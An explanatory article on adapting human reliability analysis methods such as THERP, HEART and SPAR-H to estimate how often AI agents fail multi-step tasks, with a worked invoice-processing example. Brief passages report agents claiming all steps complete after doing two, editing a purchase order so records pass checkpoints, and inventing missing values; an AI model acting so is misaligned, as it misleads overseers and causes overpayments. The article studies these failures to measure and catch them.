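# Estimating the failure probability of multi-step AI agent tasks with human reliability analysis

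## What is human reliability analysis, and why apply it to AI agents?

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is a family of engineering methods for estimating the probability that people fail at a defined task. *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2012) describes it as the predictive study of human error, typically in industries such as nuclear power, where an error can contribute to an accident. The analyst splits a job, such as isolating a leaking steam generator, into steps, assigns each step a probability of going wrong, and combines those probabilities into an estimate for the whole job. Engineers have done this for human workers since the 1950s. AI agents now carry out jobs of dozens or hundreds of steps with little supervision, and the people who assign those jobs need the same kind of estimate.

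### Agents, runs and steps

An agent is a large language model that works through a task by repeatedly choosing an action, such as running a command or looking up a record, and reading the result before choosing the next. A run is one complete attempt at a task. A step is a part of the task that can go right or wrong on its own. For example, refunding an order takes five steps: finding the customer, finding the order, checking the refund rules, working out the amount and issuing the payment.

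Researchers who study failed runs often use a finer unit, the single output. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) treats a transcript as a numbered series of outputs and defines the "mistake step" as the earliest output whose error ultimately makes the run fail. An agent might find the order with one output in one run and need nine in the next, but the job has the same five parts both times. HRA analysts start from the parts of the job, though Boring notes that the field has no agreed standard for how finely to divide them.

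Small error rates matter because a long task offers so many chances to err. If each of 100 steps fails 1% of the time, the failures are independent, and nobody repairs them, the whole task succeeds with probability

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37.

At an error rate of 0.1% per step, the probability of completing the task is about 0.90. Boring puts ordinary error probabilities for skilled human actions between roughly 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, so both error rates considered here are also plausible for a competent person. Multiplying success rates in this way is called the product rule, and it assumes that errors are independent and are never repaired. Both assumptions are doubtful for people and agents alike, and much of HRA consists of correcting them.

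Users often need an agent to complete the same task correctly every time, as when a company uses one to process refunds. Pass^k measures this as the probability that k separate runs of the same task all succeed. If an agent completes a task 90% of the time and the runs are independent, pass^8 is 0.9^8, or about 0.43. Two agents with the same average success rate over many tasks can differ in average pass^k. Suppose one agent always completes half of its tasks and never completes the other half, while another completes every task half the time. Both have an average success rate of 50%, but the average pass^2 is 50% for the first agent and 25% for the second. Safety engineers have long used a similar measure for protective equipment, which *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) lists as the probability of failure-free operation over the next N demands. *Towards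 a Science of AI Agent Reliability* makes consistency across runs one of four dimensions of reliability, along with robustness, predictability and safety, arguing that a single accuracy score hides all of them.

### From weapons assembly to reactor control rooms

HRA began in nuclear weapons work. In the early 1950s, Sandia Corporation, a contractor to the US Atomic Energy Commission, was estimating how much human errors degraded a weapon system. Alan Swain, a psychologist by training, joined Sandia in 1961 and turned the practice into a published method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which he presented at a Human Factors Society symposium in November 1962.

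Swain (1963), in *A Method for Performing a Human-Factors Reliability Analysis*, described human reliability analysis as a repeated procedure. The analyst defines the system failure of interest, lists every human operation that bears on it, predicts an error rate for each operation, works out the effect on the system, and recommends changes, then repeats these steps until the estimated damage from human error is acceptable. Swain acknowledged that little of this was new, because it was the ordinary reliability study of the day applied to people instead of hardware. He defined error broadly. A worker errs by leaving out a step, doing it wrongly, adding a step that does not belong, doing steps out of order, or finishing too late, but any of these counts only if it could make the system less likely to meet its goals. The same definition covers an AI agent that skips the tests, edits the wrong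 file or deletes a folder nobody mentioned.

HRA moved into nuclear power through probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely an accident is by tracing the chains of events that could lead to it. Each event in a chain either succeeds or fails. Engineers can take a pump's failure probability from equipment data, but for an operator who must notice an alarm and close a valve, they need a human error probability (HEP), which HRA supplies. Swain discussed the idea with the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen in 1969 and had worked out how to apply HRA to reactors by 1975, in the US risk study WASH-1400. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 made the work more urgent, and the full handbook followed in 1983. Many other methods have been developed since, and Bell and Holroyd counted 39 in a 2009 review that Boring cites.

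Whatever the method, human reliability analysis involves the three tasks listed in Kirwan's *A Guide to Practical Human Reliability Assessment* (1994): identifying the errors that can occur, quantifying how likely they are, and reducing them. In Kirwan's example of quantification, if buyers who want coffee from a vending machine get tea by mistake 1 time in 100, the human error probability (HEP) is 0.01.

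An estimate of this kind has four parts, all of which go back to THERP:

- **Steps.** The analyst splits the task and gives each step a nominal error rate, meaning its error rate under ordinary conditions.
- **Conditions.** The analyst raises or lowers that rate for performance shaping factors (PSFs), such as time pressure or poor instructions.
- **Dependence.** The analyst allows for the way an error at one step changes the chance of an error at another.
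- **Recovery.** The analyst gives credit for errors that someone notices and corrects before they spoil the result.

### The case for borrowing the method, and the case against

Swain borrowed his method from the study of machine parts. Researchers first tried to copy that study closely in the 1960s, when they set out to build data banks of human failure rates like those engineers had built for valves and pumps. None of those data banks was still in use by the time Kirwan wrote. Kirwan attributes this to the difference between people and components. A valve has a narrow function and specific inputs, whereas a person interprets the situation, chooses among a vast range of actions, and responds to many interacting conditions at work.

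AI agents resemble human workers in that their performance varies and their errors depend on context. Conventional software mostly behaves the same way when given the same input. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that a language-model agent may act differently under identical conditions, because its outputs involve random sampling, and that its behaviour can be brittle when the input changes. Human reliability analysis (HRA) is the most developed body of practice for quantifying the reliability of such variable workers, so the case for applying it to agents starts with this resemblance.

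Agents also ease the shortage of data that has troubled HRA from the start. Serious events at nuclear plants are rare, so analysts have relied on expert judgement to fill the gaps. Nobody can put the same crew through the same emergency a thousand times with no memory of earlier runs, but a tester can do almost exactly that with an agent and log every action. Higher failure rates are also easier to measure. Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, contrasts the 94% accuracy that an AI engineer might quote with the failure rates of around one in a million that nuclear process control requires. A 6% failure rate is far too high for a reactor, but a hundred runs would yield about six failures to study.

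The most obvious objection is that HRA's error tables describe people. A published rate for misreading a label, or a multiplier for stress, reflects human eyesight and nerves. Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024), in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*, consider fitting AI into the existing categories but point out that the values were not set with AI in mind. If analysts keep to conventional HRA, they would ideally have a new set of task types and context factors. The paper discusses AI as an aid to human operators, but the point applies with more force when the AI does the whole job. An agent's strengths and weaknesses also differ from a person's. *Risk Analysis Techniques* calls the agent's profile "spiky", superhuman at one complex task and prone to a sudden lapse elsewhere, so a step that people find easy may be the one that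 makes the run fail.

Even for people, error rates measured in one setting often don't apply in another. Swain warned that rates from university laboratories were often at least a hundred times higher than rates in the field, partly because experimenters set out to provoke errors. Similarly, an agent's error rate on a benchmark designed to be hard may overstate its error rate on routine office work.

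These objections apply only to the error rates in the human tables. A tester can still use the procedure by measuring an agent's error rate at each step and repeating the measurements for each new model. Kirwan's complaint about the data banks is more serious. If a worker can choose its own route through a task, a list of steps drawn up in advance may not describe what it does, and accurate error rates for those steps would then not produce an accurate prediction. Whether this happens with agents needs to be tested, and the accuracy of HRA is still unsettled even for people.

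### What researchers have proposed so far

Four researchers at the Battelle Memorial Institute, a US research organisation, make the most direct proposal to apply human safety practice to agents. In *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, a short paper for the agent-systems conference AAMAS, Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025) start from the premise that human error is unavoidable but manageable. They take the "dirty dozen", a list of twelve common causes of human error, and look for the counterpart of each in an agent built on a generative model. The table gives five of the twelve pairs. The last column, added here, gives a condition that a tester could vary to measure the effect.

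| Cause of error in people | Counterpart in an agent, after Bellay and colleagues | Condition a tester could vary |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | The decision needs more context than the agent can process | Amount of text the agent has already taken in |
| Stress | The environment changes faster than the model can respond | Speed at which the task's data change |
| Distraction | Material in the context draws attention away from policies | Amount of irrelevant material |
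| Pressure | The agent puts speed ahead of reflection and accuracy | Limit on time or on length of reasoning |
| Lack of resources | The agent has no access to the right software interface | Tools available |

Some pairs match less closely than others. For agents, the paper uses "lack of assertiveness" to mean output that isn't relevant enough to its recipient, which is a different fault. But the rows above resemble a first draft of a list of PSFs for agents, and this is probably the paper's most useful contribution to an HRA.

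Bellay and colleagues distinguish the person approach to error, which blames the individual and responds with training or discipline, from the system approach, which redesigns the surroundings so that inevitable errors do less harm. They think most work on AI safety has followed the person approach, by retraining the model, and they want more attention to the system. They suggest passing data-heavy subtasks to specialised agents so that the main agent's context does not overflow, and restricting the language of inputs and outputs so that outside software can check them. They also suggest adding a step in which the agent works through the consequences of a plan before acting, and recording reasons so that investigators can find the root cause later. In one of their examples, an agent with a five-step task may succeed after doing only steps 1 and 5 and still report all five as complete, so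 agents' own reports are a poor source of step error rates. The paper is conceptual and contains no error rates or method for estimating them.

Other researchers have studied how to identify agents' errors. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) adapts human-factors methods to explain past agent incidents as the result of a chain of causes, including design choices and outside conditions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces 95 failed runs back to the earliest step where the run went wrong in a way that led to the failure, and classifies that step as a decision in 40 of them. An analyst can use such counts to decide where to look for errors, but calculating an error rate also requires the number of times agents faced the same kind of decision and got it right.

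A separate and more active line of work uses language models to help analysts estimate human errors rather than AI agents' errors. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *KRAIL*, built a system that takes under 150 seconds to break down a description of human work and retrieve a base HEP from US regulatory data, with an expert approving the match. Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025), in *From Checklists to Chatbots*, had Claude Opus 4.1 draft an HRA of a reactor accident. Two experts found that the model had skipped the required task analysis and mixed in terms from other methods. Hildebrandt (2026), in *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis*, responds by restricting the model to fixed steps with human review.

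As of December 2026, no published study appears to have applied a full HRA to an AI agent, from task analysis to a predicted failure probability, and then compared the prediction with the agent's actual failure rate. HRA researchers have had little reason to try. Skogstad and colleagues observe that once people leave the decision loop, no human actions remain to assess. Bye asks whether analysts can treat the AI part by itself but does not answer the question.

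The closest related work is a software reliability paper, *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026). It estimates a range for the reliability of a team of agents by feeding a range of failure probabilities for each agent into a Bayesian network, a graph of conditional probabilities that encodes how one agent's failure leads to another's. Unlike the product rule, this model captures the fact that running several copies of the last agent does not help if an early agent passes on a wrong but well-formed result, because every copy receives the same bad input. However, the model treats each agent as a single unit and needs its failure probability as an input. An HRA would aim to estimate that probability for an agent working alone through a hundred steps.

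## How is a task split into steps, and where do the error rates come from?

THERP, the method Swain developed at Sandia, is still the clearest illustration of how an HRA estimate is made. Its models and error rates are in Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, which Swain and H. E. Guttmann completed in 1983. A shorter companion volume, *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983), is easier to follow because it covers a single analysis from the first plant visit to the final probability. In its example, a reactor has been losing coolant through a small leak for about an hour, and the operators are working through a written emergency procedure.

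### From a written procedure to a probability

The analyst first learns the job by asking questions as an operator talks through the procedure, until the analyst could do the work or at least follow everything the operator does. These conversations reveal facts missing from the written procedure. At the plant in the example, "verifying" that a valve is open includes opening it if it is closed. The operators also start the cooldown from memory because they know that procedure so well.

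The next step is the task analysis, a table with a row for each action. Each row lists the equipment, what the operator must do to it, the display that shows whether the action worked, and the likely errors. These include errors of omission, where the operator leaves the action out, and errors of commission, where the operator does it wrongly, for instance by misreading a gauge, choosing the wrong switch or turning the right switch the wrong way. The analyst judges which errors could really happen. For example, a valve that stands alone in a stairwell gets no selection error, because there is nothing to confuse it with. Bell and Swain identify 27 possible errors for the work inside the control room.

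How the analyst groups actions affects the result. Bell and Swain count several actions as one task if the operator treats them as a unit or the system needs them done as a whole. One line of the procedure has the operator adjust four adjacent valve switches. An operator who forgets one will forget all four, so Bell and Swain enter a single omission with a probability of 0.01. Four separate omissions would have added up to about 0.04.

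The analyst then draws the errors as an event tree. Each error is a fork, with success on the left and failure on the right. The forks run down the page in the order the errors could occur, and every probability below the first fork is conditional on what has happened higher up. Bell and Swain extend the tree only along the branch where everything has gone right so far, and they leave rescues from the failure branches for a later stage. According to *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (Kelly and Boring, 2009), a training course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, analysts no longer use these trees much. Most now put human errors straight into the fault trees and event trees of the wider risk assessment.

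The nominal error rates come from the handbook's tables. These are some of the entries that Bell and Swain use:

| Error | Nominal error rate | Error factor |
|---|---|---|
| Omitting an item from a long written procedure (more than ten items) with no boxes to tick | 0.01 | 3 |
| Misreading a number on a digital display | 0.001 | 3 |
| Misreading a number on a chart recorder | 0.006 | 3 |
| Misreading a number from a graph | 0.01 | 3 |
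| Choosing the wrong switch among similar ones that only their labels distinguish | 0.003 | 3 |

The error factor expresses how uncertain the nominal rate is. THERP treats the nominal rate as the median of a lognormal distribution, which is skewed with a long upper tail. Dividing the rate by the error factor gives the 5th percentile and multiplying gives the 95th, so a rate of 0.01 with an error factor of 3 represents a range from about 0.003 to 0.03. The mean is higher than the median, by about 25% when the error factor is 3. Bell and Swain caution that the bounds are based on judgement and are not statistical confidence limits.

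The last stage is multiplication. In the example, the engineers responsible for the wider risk model decide that 9 of the 27 errors could make the response fail. They set 2 aside for separate study and treat the other 16 as harmless. At the nominal rates, the probability of avoiding all nine is

0.99^4 × 0.994 × 0.997 × 0.999^3 ≈ 0.949.

Bell and Swain then raise the error rates to account for stress and allow for a second operator who catches some of the errors, which brings the probability of success to 0.918. Deciding which errors count as failures had an effect of similar size. If the 16 harmless errors had also counted, the nominal probability of success would have been 0.910, and the probability of failure 9.0% instead of 5.1%.

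### An agent processes an invoice

Suppose a company gives an agent the job of processing supplier invoices. The agent receives an invoice by email, checks it against the company's records and schedules the payment. A task analysis in the style of THERP might look like this:

| Step | Possible omission | Possible error of commission |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the invoice | Misses the second page | Reads 1,350 as 1,530 |
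| 2. Find the supplier's record | Relies on the name on the invoice | Picks a supplier with a similar name |
| 3. Check the bank details | Does not compare them with the record | Accepts an account number with one wrong digit |
| 4. Find the purchase order | Carries on without one | Attaches an old order |
| 5. Confirm delivery | Assumes the goods arrived | Uses the receipt for another delivery |
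| 6. Compare quantities and prices | Checks only the total | Accepts a price above the agreed one |
| 7. Look for a duplicate | Does not search past invoices | Searches for the wrong invoice number |
| 8. Check the tax | Copies the figure unchecked | Applies the wrong rate |
| 9. Assign an expense account | Leaves the default | Charges the wrong department |
| 10. Schedule the payment | Leaves the invoice as a draft | Enters the wrong date |

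Assume that each step has an error rate of 2%, covering omission and commission together, and that any error spoils the result. The 2% is a round number for the sake of the example and does not come from a measurement. By the product rule, the agent processes an invoice correctly with probability

0.98^10 ≈ 0.817,

so about 18 invoices in 100 contain an error.

An error factor of 3 on the 2% would put each step's rate between 0.67% and 6%. The agent would succeed 93.5% of the time if all ten steps had the low rate and 53.9% of the time if all ten had the high rate. Bell and Swain recommend this kind of best-case and worst-case calculation when the inputs are doubtful. The same model carries out all ten steps, so an analyst who overestimates its reliability at one step will probably do so at others. If the errors in the ten rates were unrelated, the range would be too wide, because some rates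 would be too high and others too low.

### How big is a step?

THERP's tables give rates for errors such as misreading one meter or omitting one item from a procedure, so an analyst must split the task into steps of that size. No such tables exist for agents. Kelly and Boring note that even in ordinary HRA, the same action can appear as "turn it off" or as three actions: finding the switch, turning it and checking that the light has gone out. For an agent, a step could be as small as a token (a word or part of a word), or it could be a tool call, a subtask such as finding the purchase order, or the work a person would do in one minute.

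The estimate should not depend on this choice. If a step with error rate p consists of m equal and independent parts, the error rate q of each part must satisfy

(1 − q)^m = 1 − p.

Suppose each of the ten invoice steps takes four tool calls, or 40 in all. An error rate of 2% per step then becomes about 0.5% per call, and the agent still succeeds on 81.7% of invoices. If an analyst changed the number of steps but kept the 2%, the estimated success rate would change to 45% with 40 calls, or 90% with five larger steps. Saying that an agent is "98% reliable per step" therefore means little without a definition of the step.

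Converting the rates correctly solves the problem only for the task they were measured on. Suppose the company gives the agent a job with 20 subtasks of two tool calls each. At an error rate of 2% per subtask, the predicted success rate is 0.98^20, or 67%. At 0.5% per call, the 40 calls again give 82%. Both error rates are correct for the invoice task, but the predictions differ, so at least one of them is wrong. The better unit is the one whose error rate varies least between jobs, which only measurement can show.

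Tokens, tool calls and human minutes are all poor units for defining steps. An agent can double its token count by writing longer explanations, with little added risk. Tool calls are easy to count in a log, but their number depends partly on how the run is going. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers on how agents fail, describes coding agents that reread files and repeat failed calls as a conversation grows longer, so a high call count can be a symptom of failure. An agent can also write a short program that does several subtasks at once, using fewer calls than there are subtasks. Human minutes allow comparisons between very different jobs, but they do not show where in a job the agent is likely to err.

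For a defined workflow like the invoice task, the subtask is probably the best choice of step. The analyst can list the subtasks before the run begins, and each has a result that someone can check. Some subtasks will be harder than others, but the method allows a different error rate for each, and the uniform 2% is only a convenience.

### When the agent takes another route

Bell and Swain assume that operators follow the order of the written procedure. If there is evidence that they don't, the analyst redraws the tree. But an agent may take a different route on every run. It might fetch the supplier's record, the purchase order and the delivery receipt with one query, or look for a duplicate first and stop when it finds one. Agents' own reports are unreliable, so the analyst has to read the logs of many runs instead of interviewing the agent.

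Defining steps by their results helps because an agent can reach the same result by different routes. For example, step 4 can be defined as "the right purchase order is attached to the invoice" rather than "search the orders by number", which would exclude a run that finds the order another way. Each result can serve as a checkpoint, a fixed point in the task where the tester records whether the run is still correct. Some invoices need their own branch. If the company never issued a purchase order, the correct action at step 4 may be to stop and ask someone.

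Checkpoints do not catch actions that nobody asked for. Bell and Swain estimate the chance that an operator reaches for the wrong switch, but this kind of analysis does not usually predict which wrong switch the operator will choose or consider its effect on the plant. They say analysts only occasionally consider acts outside the procedure. The gap is more serious for an agent with wide access to a company's systems. An agent that finds a price mismatch at step 6 could edit the purchase order to agree with the invoice. The records would then match at every checkpoint, and the company would overpay. To catch this, a tester has to compare all the records before and after the run and look for changes the task did not call for.

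### Failures that belong to no step

Albayaydh and colleagues sorted more than sixty named types of agent error into six clusters, which give a fair picture of the errors a step list covers. Tool-use errors fit the list well. ToolScan, a 2024 classification that their synthesis draws on, names seven types. Making too few calls is an error of omission. Inventing a function name, getting the name, type or value of an input wrong, and producing output in an invalid format are errors of commission. Only the seventh type, redundant calls, has no place in the list, and a repeated look-up often does no harm.

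Some planning errors can't be traced to a single step. In TravelPlanner, a 2024 test that Albayaydh and colleagues discuss, an agent must plan a trip of several days that meets many requirements at once. GPT-4 produced an acceptable plan 0.6% of the time, although it met individual requirements far more often. Stronger reasoning models later reached about 10%, and about 65% with external programs that checked the plans. A hotel and a flight can each be reasonable but together exceed the budget. Similarly, three invoices may each be smaller than the purchase order they refer to and pass all ten checks, yet together exceed it.

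An agent can also lose track of the goal. Albayaydh and colleagues report this in travel planning, where agents focused too narrowly on part of the task, and in long web tasks, where agents repeated unproductive actions. Suppose the invoice agent can't find a purchase order at step 4, starts tidying the order database and never returns to the invoice. The step list would show six omissions, from step 5 to step 10, but all six come from one failure. An analyst who entered six separate omission rates would misjudge how often that failure happens.

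The agent can also misread the goal. If the manager wanted the invoice prepared for approval and the agent paid it, the task has failed, even though the agent may have done all ten steps correctly.

Researchers who trace a failed run back to its "mistake step" attribute a bad plan to the output in which the agent first committed to it. This helps with repairing the agent, but that output may not match any step on the analyst's list, in which case the analyst still has no error rate for the failure.

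THERP has a similar gap. Most of the handbook's rates describe people following rules, and Bell and Swain acknowledge that there was relatively little information on errors of interpretation and decision-making. Their example assumes that the operators have already diagnosed the leak correctly, so the 0.918 holds only if they have. For diagnosis, the handbook has a separate model, which gives the probability that the whole crew fails to recognise an event as a function of the time since the first clear sign of it. An analyst can treat agents in the same way:

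P(success) = P(right goal and plan) × P(all steps right, given the right goal and plan).

If the invoice agent misunderstands the job 5% of the time, its estimated chance of success falls from 81.7% to 0.95 × 0.817, or 77.6%. The reduction may well be larger in practice, given that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* traced 40 of 95 failed runs to a decision. This adjustment covers only misunderstandings at the start, but an agent can lose track of the goal at any point, and a longer run gives it more opportunities to do so.

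### Tables, judgement and measurement

Most of THERP's error rates for reactor operators are extrapolated from other kinds of work that seemed to make similar demands on people, and few come from counting errors made in reactors. Bell and Swain tell analysts to use better data wherever they can find it. The rates are for qualified staff with at least six months in the job, working under no unusual stress and with adequate light and quiet.

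Little of the data in the human tables applies to agents. People misread a chart recorder six times as often as a digital display, but that difference is irrelevant to an agent that receives the value through a software interface. Agents also make errors that the tables don't list. For example, Albayaydh and colleagues report that when an instruction lacks a necessary detail, models tend to make up a plausible value instead of asking for it. An invoice with no order number could lead to this error. The tables are still useful for choosing what to test, such as whether a checklist reduces omissions.

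When the tables have no error rate for a step, HRA analysts ask experts to estimate one. In ATHEANA, a later method from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, people who know the plant each propose a probability, using reference points such as 0.1 for an action that "infrequently" fails and 0.01 for one that is "unlikely" to fail. They then explain their reasoning, revise their figures and try to agree. Experts on agents would have less evidence to draw on, because their sense of which steps are hard comes partly from watching people and partly from older models.

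Judgement is more useful for deciding what to measure. Kelly and Boring describe a screening method in which the analyst gives an uncertain error a deliberately high probability, such as 0.5, and sees whether the overall risk changes much. If it doesn't, measuring the rate precisely isn't worth the effort. A company that reviews its expense accounts every month might find that it can ignore errors at step 9.

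The remaining option is to run the agent and count its failures. This mainly requires computing power and a reliable way to grade the results. If a step's true error rate is 2%, about 750 trials are enough to estimate it to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. Ten such steps would need about 7,500 trials. Rarer errors need more trials. Showing with 95% confidence that a rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

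Measuring steps separately saves little work if the tester can run the whole task. The 7,500 trials would estimate the invoice task's success rate to within about 2.6 percentage points. About 820 complete runs would give the same precision and contain 8,200 steps, which is nearly the same amount of work. Complete runs also include the misread goals and abandoned plans that separate tests leave out. Step rates are still useful because they show which step to improve, and they may allow a prediction for a task that is too long, too expensive or too dangerous to run hundreds of times.

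Error rates measured for agents go out of date quickly. Kelly and Boring's 2009 course could still include THERP's tables from 1983 because people had not changed much. On WebArena, a test of tasks on websites, Albayaydh and colleagues report that the best agents' success rate rose from about 14% to 61.7% in roughly eighteen months. The later figure came from a system with specialised software around the model. An error table for the earlier agents would have been useless for the later ones. A company that wants current rates should keep its step definitions, test cases and grading rules, and repeat the measurements whenever the model or the software around it changes.

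An error rate can also be wrong from the start if the tester measures the step in isolation. To test step 6 alone, the tester gives the agent a correct invoice and the correct order and asks it to compare them. In a real run, the agent reaches step 6 with everything it has read and done so far in its context, including dead ends. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a 2025 study of web agents in which success rates fell from 40–50% on short versions of a task to below 10% when the same task followed a long history of other interactions, even though the model still had access to the necessary information. They also cite earlier work on the "compositionality gap", in which models often answered each part of a question correctly but still got the whole question wrong.

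A tester can avoid this problem by measuring the steps inside complete runs. The rate for step 6 is then the share of runs that fail at step 6 among those that were still correct after step 5, which is the conditional probability that the event tree calls for. Suppose that, out of 1,000 runs, 980 are correct after step 1, 960 after step 2, and so on down to 817 after step 10. Multiplying the conditional success rates gives

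980/1,000 × 960/980 × … = 817/1,000,

because everything between the first denominator and the last numerator cancels. For this task the multiplication is exact, whether or not the errors are independent, provided that no run recovers after failing a checkpoint. It also yields nothing that the tester could not have learned by counting the 817 correct invoices. The multiplication becomes a prediction only when an analyst applies the rates to a task that the agent has not yet run.

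## Which conditions change an agent's error rate, and by how much?

An analyst who applies error rates measured on one job to another has to allow for changes in conditions, such as vaguer instructions or longer records to search. In HRA, analysts do this with performance shaping factors (PSFs), which usually multiply the nominal error rate by numbers from a table.

### How HRA adjusts an error rate

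J. C. Williams introduced the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) in the mid-1980s, and analysts in Britain still use it widely. The analyst chooses the generic task type that best fits the work, looks through a list of conditions that make errors likelier, and calculates

HEP = G × ∏ [(Eᵢ − 1) × Aᵢ + 1].

G is the error rate of the generic task. Eᵢ is the maximum effect of condition i, the factor by which it multiplies the error rate when fully present. Aᵢ is the assessed proportion, the analyst's judgement of how fully the condition is present, from 0 to 1. The symbol ∏ means the analyst multiplies the brackets for all the conditions together. A condition that is absent has a bracket of 1, so it doesn't change the error rate.

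In a standard example, an inexperienced operator has to isolate a bypass route at a plant that may soon close. The generic error rate is 0.003. Inexperience has a maximum effect of 3 and an assessed proportion of 0.4, so its multiplier is (3 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 1.8. The other multipliers are 6.0 for using a technique opposite to the familiar one, 3.4 for misjudging the risk, 2.2 for conflicting objectives and 1.12 for low morale. Together, the five multipliers raise the rate about 90-fold, to 0.27. If the analyst had assessed the proportion for the opposite technique at 0.5, the result would have been 0.16. Williams never fully released the data behind the maximum effects, so other researchers can't check them in detail.

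SPAR-H, a simplified method that Idaho National Laboratory developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, starts from just two nominal rates. N is 0.01 for diagnosis, which means working out what is happening and what to do, and 0.001 for carrying out an action. The analyst rates eight conditions, multiplies their eight factors together to get C, and calculates

HEP = N × C.

With several adverse conditions this can exceed one. Suppose a diagnosis has incomplete procedures (a factor of 20), a poor display (10) and moderate complexity (2). Then C is 400 and N × C is 4, which can't be a probability. When three or more conditions are adverse, SPAR-H analysts therefore use

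HEP = N × C / [N × (C − 1) + 1],

which gives 0.80 in this case. The corrected formula multiplies the odds of an error, p/(1 − p), by C instead of multiplying the probability p. Odds have no upper limit, so the probability stays below one however large C becomes. When N × C is small, the two formulas give nearly the same answer.

The SPAR-H manual does not explain clearly where its multipliers come from. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) traces most of them to THERP, so they rest largely on the same extrapolation and judgement as THERP's tables.

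A newer method from the same regulator, the Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS), lets a factor have a different weight for each of five activities: detecting information, understanding it, deciding, acting and coordinating between teams. A dim display makes an operator more likely to miss a signal but may not affect the decision that follows. Similarly, a long file of past invoices might raise an agent's error rate when it searches for a duplicate but not when it enters a payment date. For most factors, IDHEAS analysts also add the effects by default, whereas HEART multiplies them. Two conditions that each triple the error rate would therefore multiply it by 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 in IDHEAS and by 3 × 3 = 9 in HEART.

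### Which human factors carry over

The table lists SPAR-H's eight conditions with their factors for diagnosis. The last column, added here, gives the nearest counterpart for an agent.

| Condition in SPAR-H | Factor, best to worst | Nearest counterpart for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | 0.01 to 10 | Limit on reasoning or on number of actions |
| Stress | 1 to 5 | None |
| Complexity | 0.1 to 5 | Amount of reasoning the step needs |
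| Experience and training | 0.5 to 10 | How the developer trained the model |
| Procedures | 0.5 to 50 | Instructions in the prompt |
| Ergonomics | 0.5 to 50 | Design of the tools and their error messages |
| Fitness for duty | 1 to 5 | None |
| Work processes | 0.8 to 2 | Loosely, the software that hands work to the model |

SPAR-H sets the probability of failure to 1 if there is too little time to do the job or the operator is unfit to work.

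Stress and fitness for duty, which includes fatigue, affect people through the body. A model's weights do not change during a run, and its thousandth run of the day should go as well as its first. Bellay and colleagues propose counterparts for fatigue and stress, but these are separate conditions, and a tester would need new measurements of their effects.

The best measurements for complexity, available time and training come from *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues, 2026). Li and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly three times out of three when asked alone, and put 3, 6, 10 or 20 unrelated ones into a single prompt. They graded each answer separately, so that having more chances to fail could not by itself lower accuracy, and they measured accuracy on each question alone in fresh runs. With ten questions from GPQA-Diamond,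 a set of graduate-level science questions, the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 fell by about 7 percentage points. Several smaller open models lost more. The models lost no accuracy on two sets of questions that need little reasoning.

The models reasoned less about each question when they had more questions to answer. If T(k) is the number of reasoning tokens a model spends on a question in a group of k, then approximately

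T(k)/T(1) = kᵐ,

with a median m of −0.54 across the open models and datasets. At that value, a question in a group of ten gets about 29% of the reasoning it would get alone. The models cut easy and hard questions by about the same proportion. Easy questions could spare the reasoning, but questions that had needed long reasoning often failed. When the researchers cut the reasoning short themselves with a fixed limit, which is the closest thing here to time pressure, accuracy generally fell further for the same reduction.

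Li and colleagues also tested one model, OLMo 3 7B, at three stages of its training. Its reasoning shrank at a similar rate at every stage, but after the last stage, reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, the model lost substantially less accuracy for the same reduction in reasoning. Training thus made the model more tolerant of the condition, as experience might for a person.

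The effect of instructions is harder to assess. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, gave models 2,000 short texts and asked which of two labels applied to more of them. They tried three alternatives to the standard prompt on three models. One stressed that every text mattered, another also suggested counting in groups, and in the third the model wrote its own instructions. None improved accuracy consistently. But the standard prompt was already clear, and SPAR-H's factor of 50 is for having no procedure at all, so an analyst can't use these results to estimate how an agent would do without instructions.

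None of these experiments varied the design of an agent's tools. A tester could easily do this by running the same task with changes such as clearer function names or more informative error messages.

### Many items and long contexts

The human reliability tables have no entries for some conditions, including context length, the number of items the model handles at once, the sampling settings that control how random its outputs are, and the scaffold. The scaffold is the software around the model that writes its prompts, runs its tools and selects the information it receives.

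Tasks with more items usually also have longer contexts. To separate the two effects, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, gave sixteen models simple tasks such as counting the positive reviews in a list. They used only items that all the comparison models had labelled correctly when given one at a time. Success declined slowly up to about 100 items, dropped noticeably beyond 200, and was below 20% for every model at 2,000.

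The low success rate at 2,000 items is not enough to show that the error rate per item had risen, because the model had to get the total exactly right. If it had an independent 0.1% chance of mislabelling each item, its chance of labelling all 2,000 correctly would be 13.5% by the product rule.

Better evidence comes from a version of the test where the models had to label every item before giving the total. Grok 4 Fast mislabelled at least one item in only 22% of its runs, but in those runs it got an average of 117 items wrong. No run had more than 2,000 items, so its average error rate in those runs was at least 5.9%. At that rate, it would label 50 items without a mistake only about 5% of the time, and more than half of all runs had 50 items or more. Its error rate must therefore have been much higher in some runs than in others.

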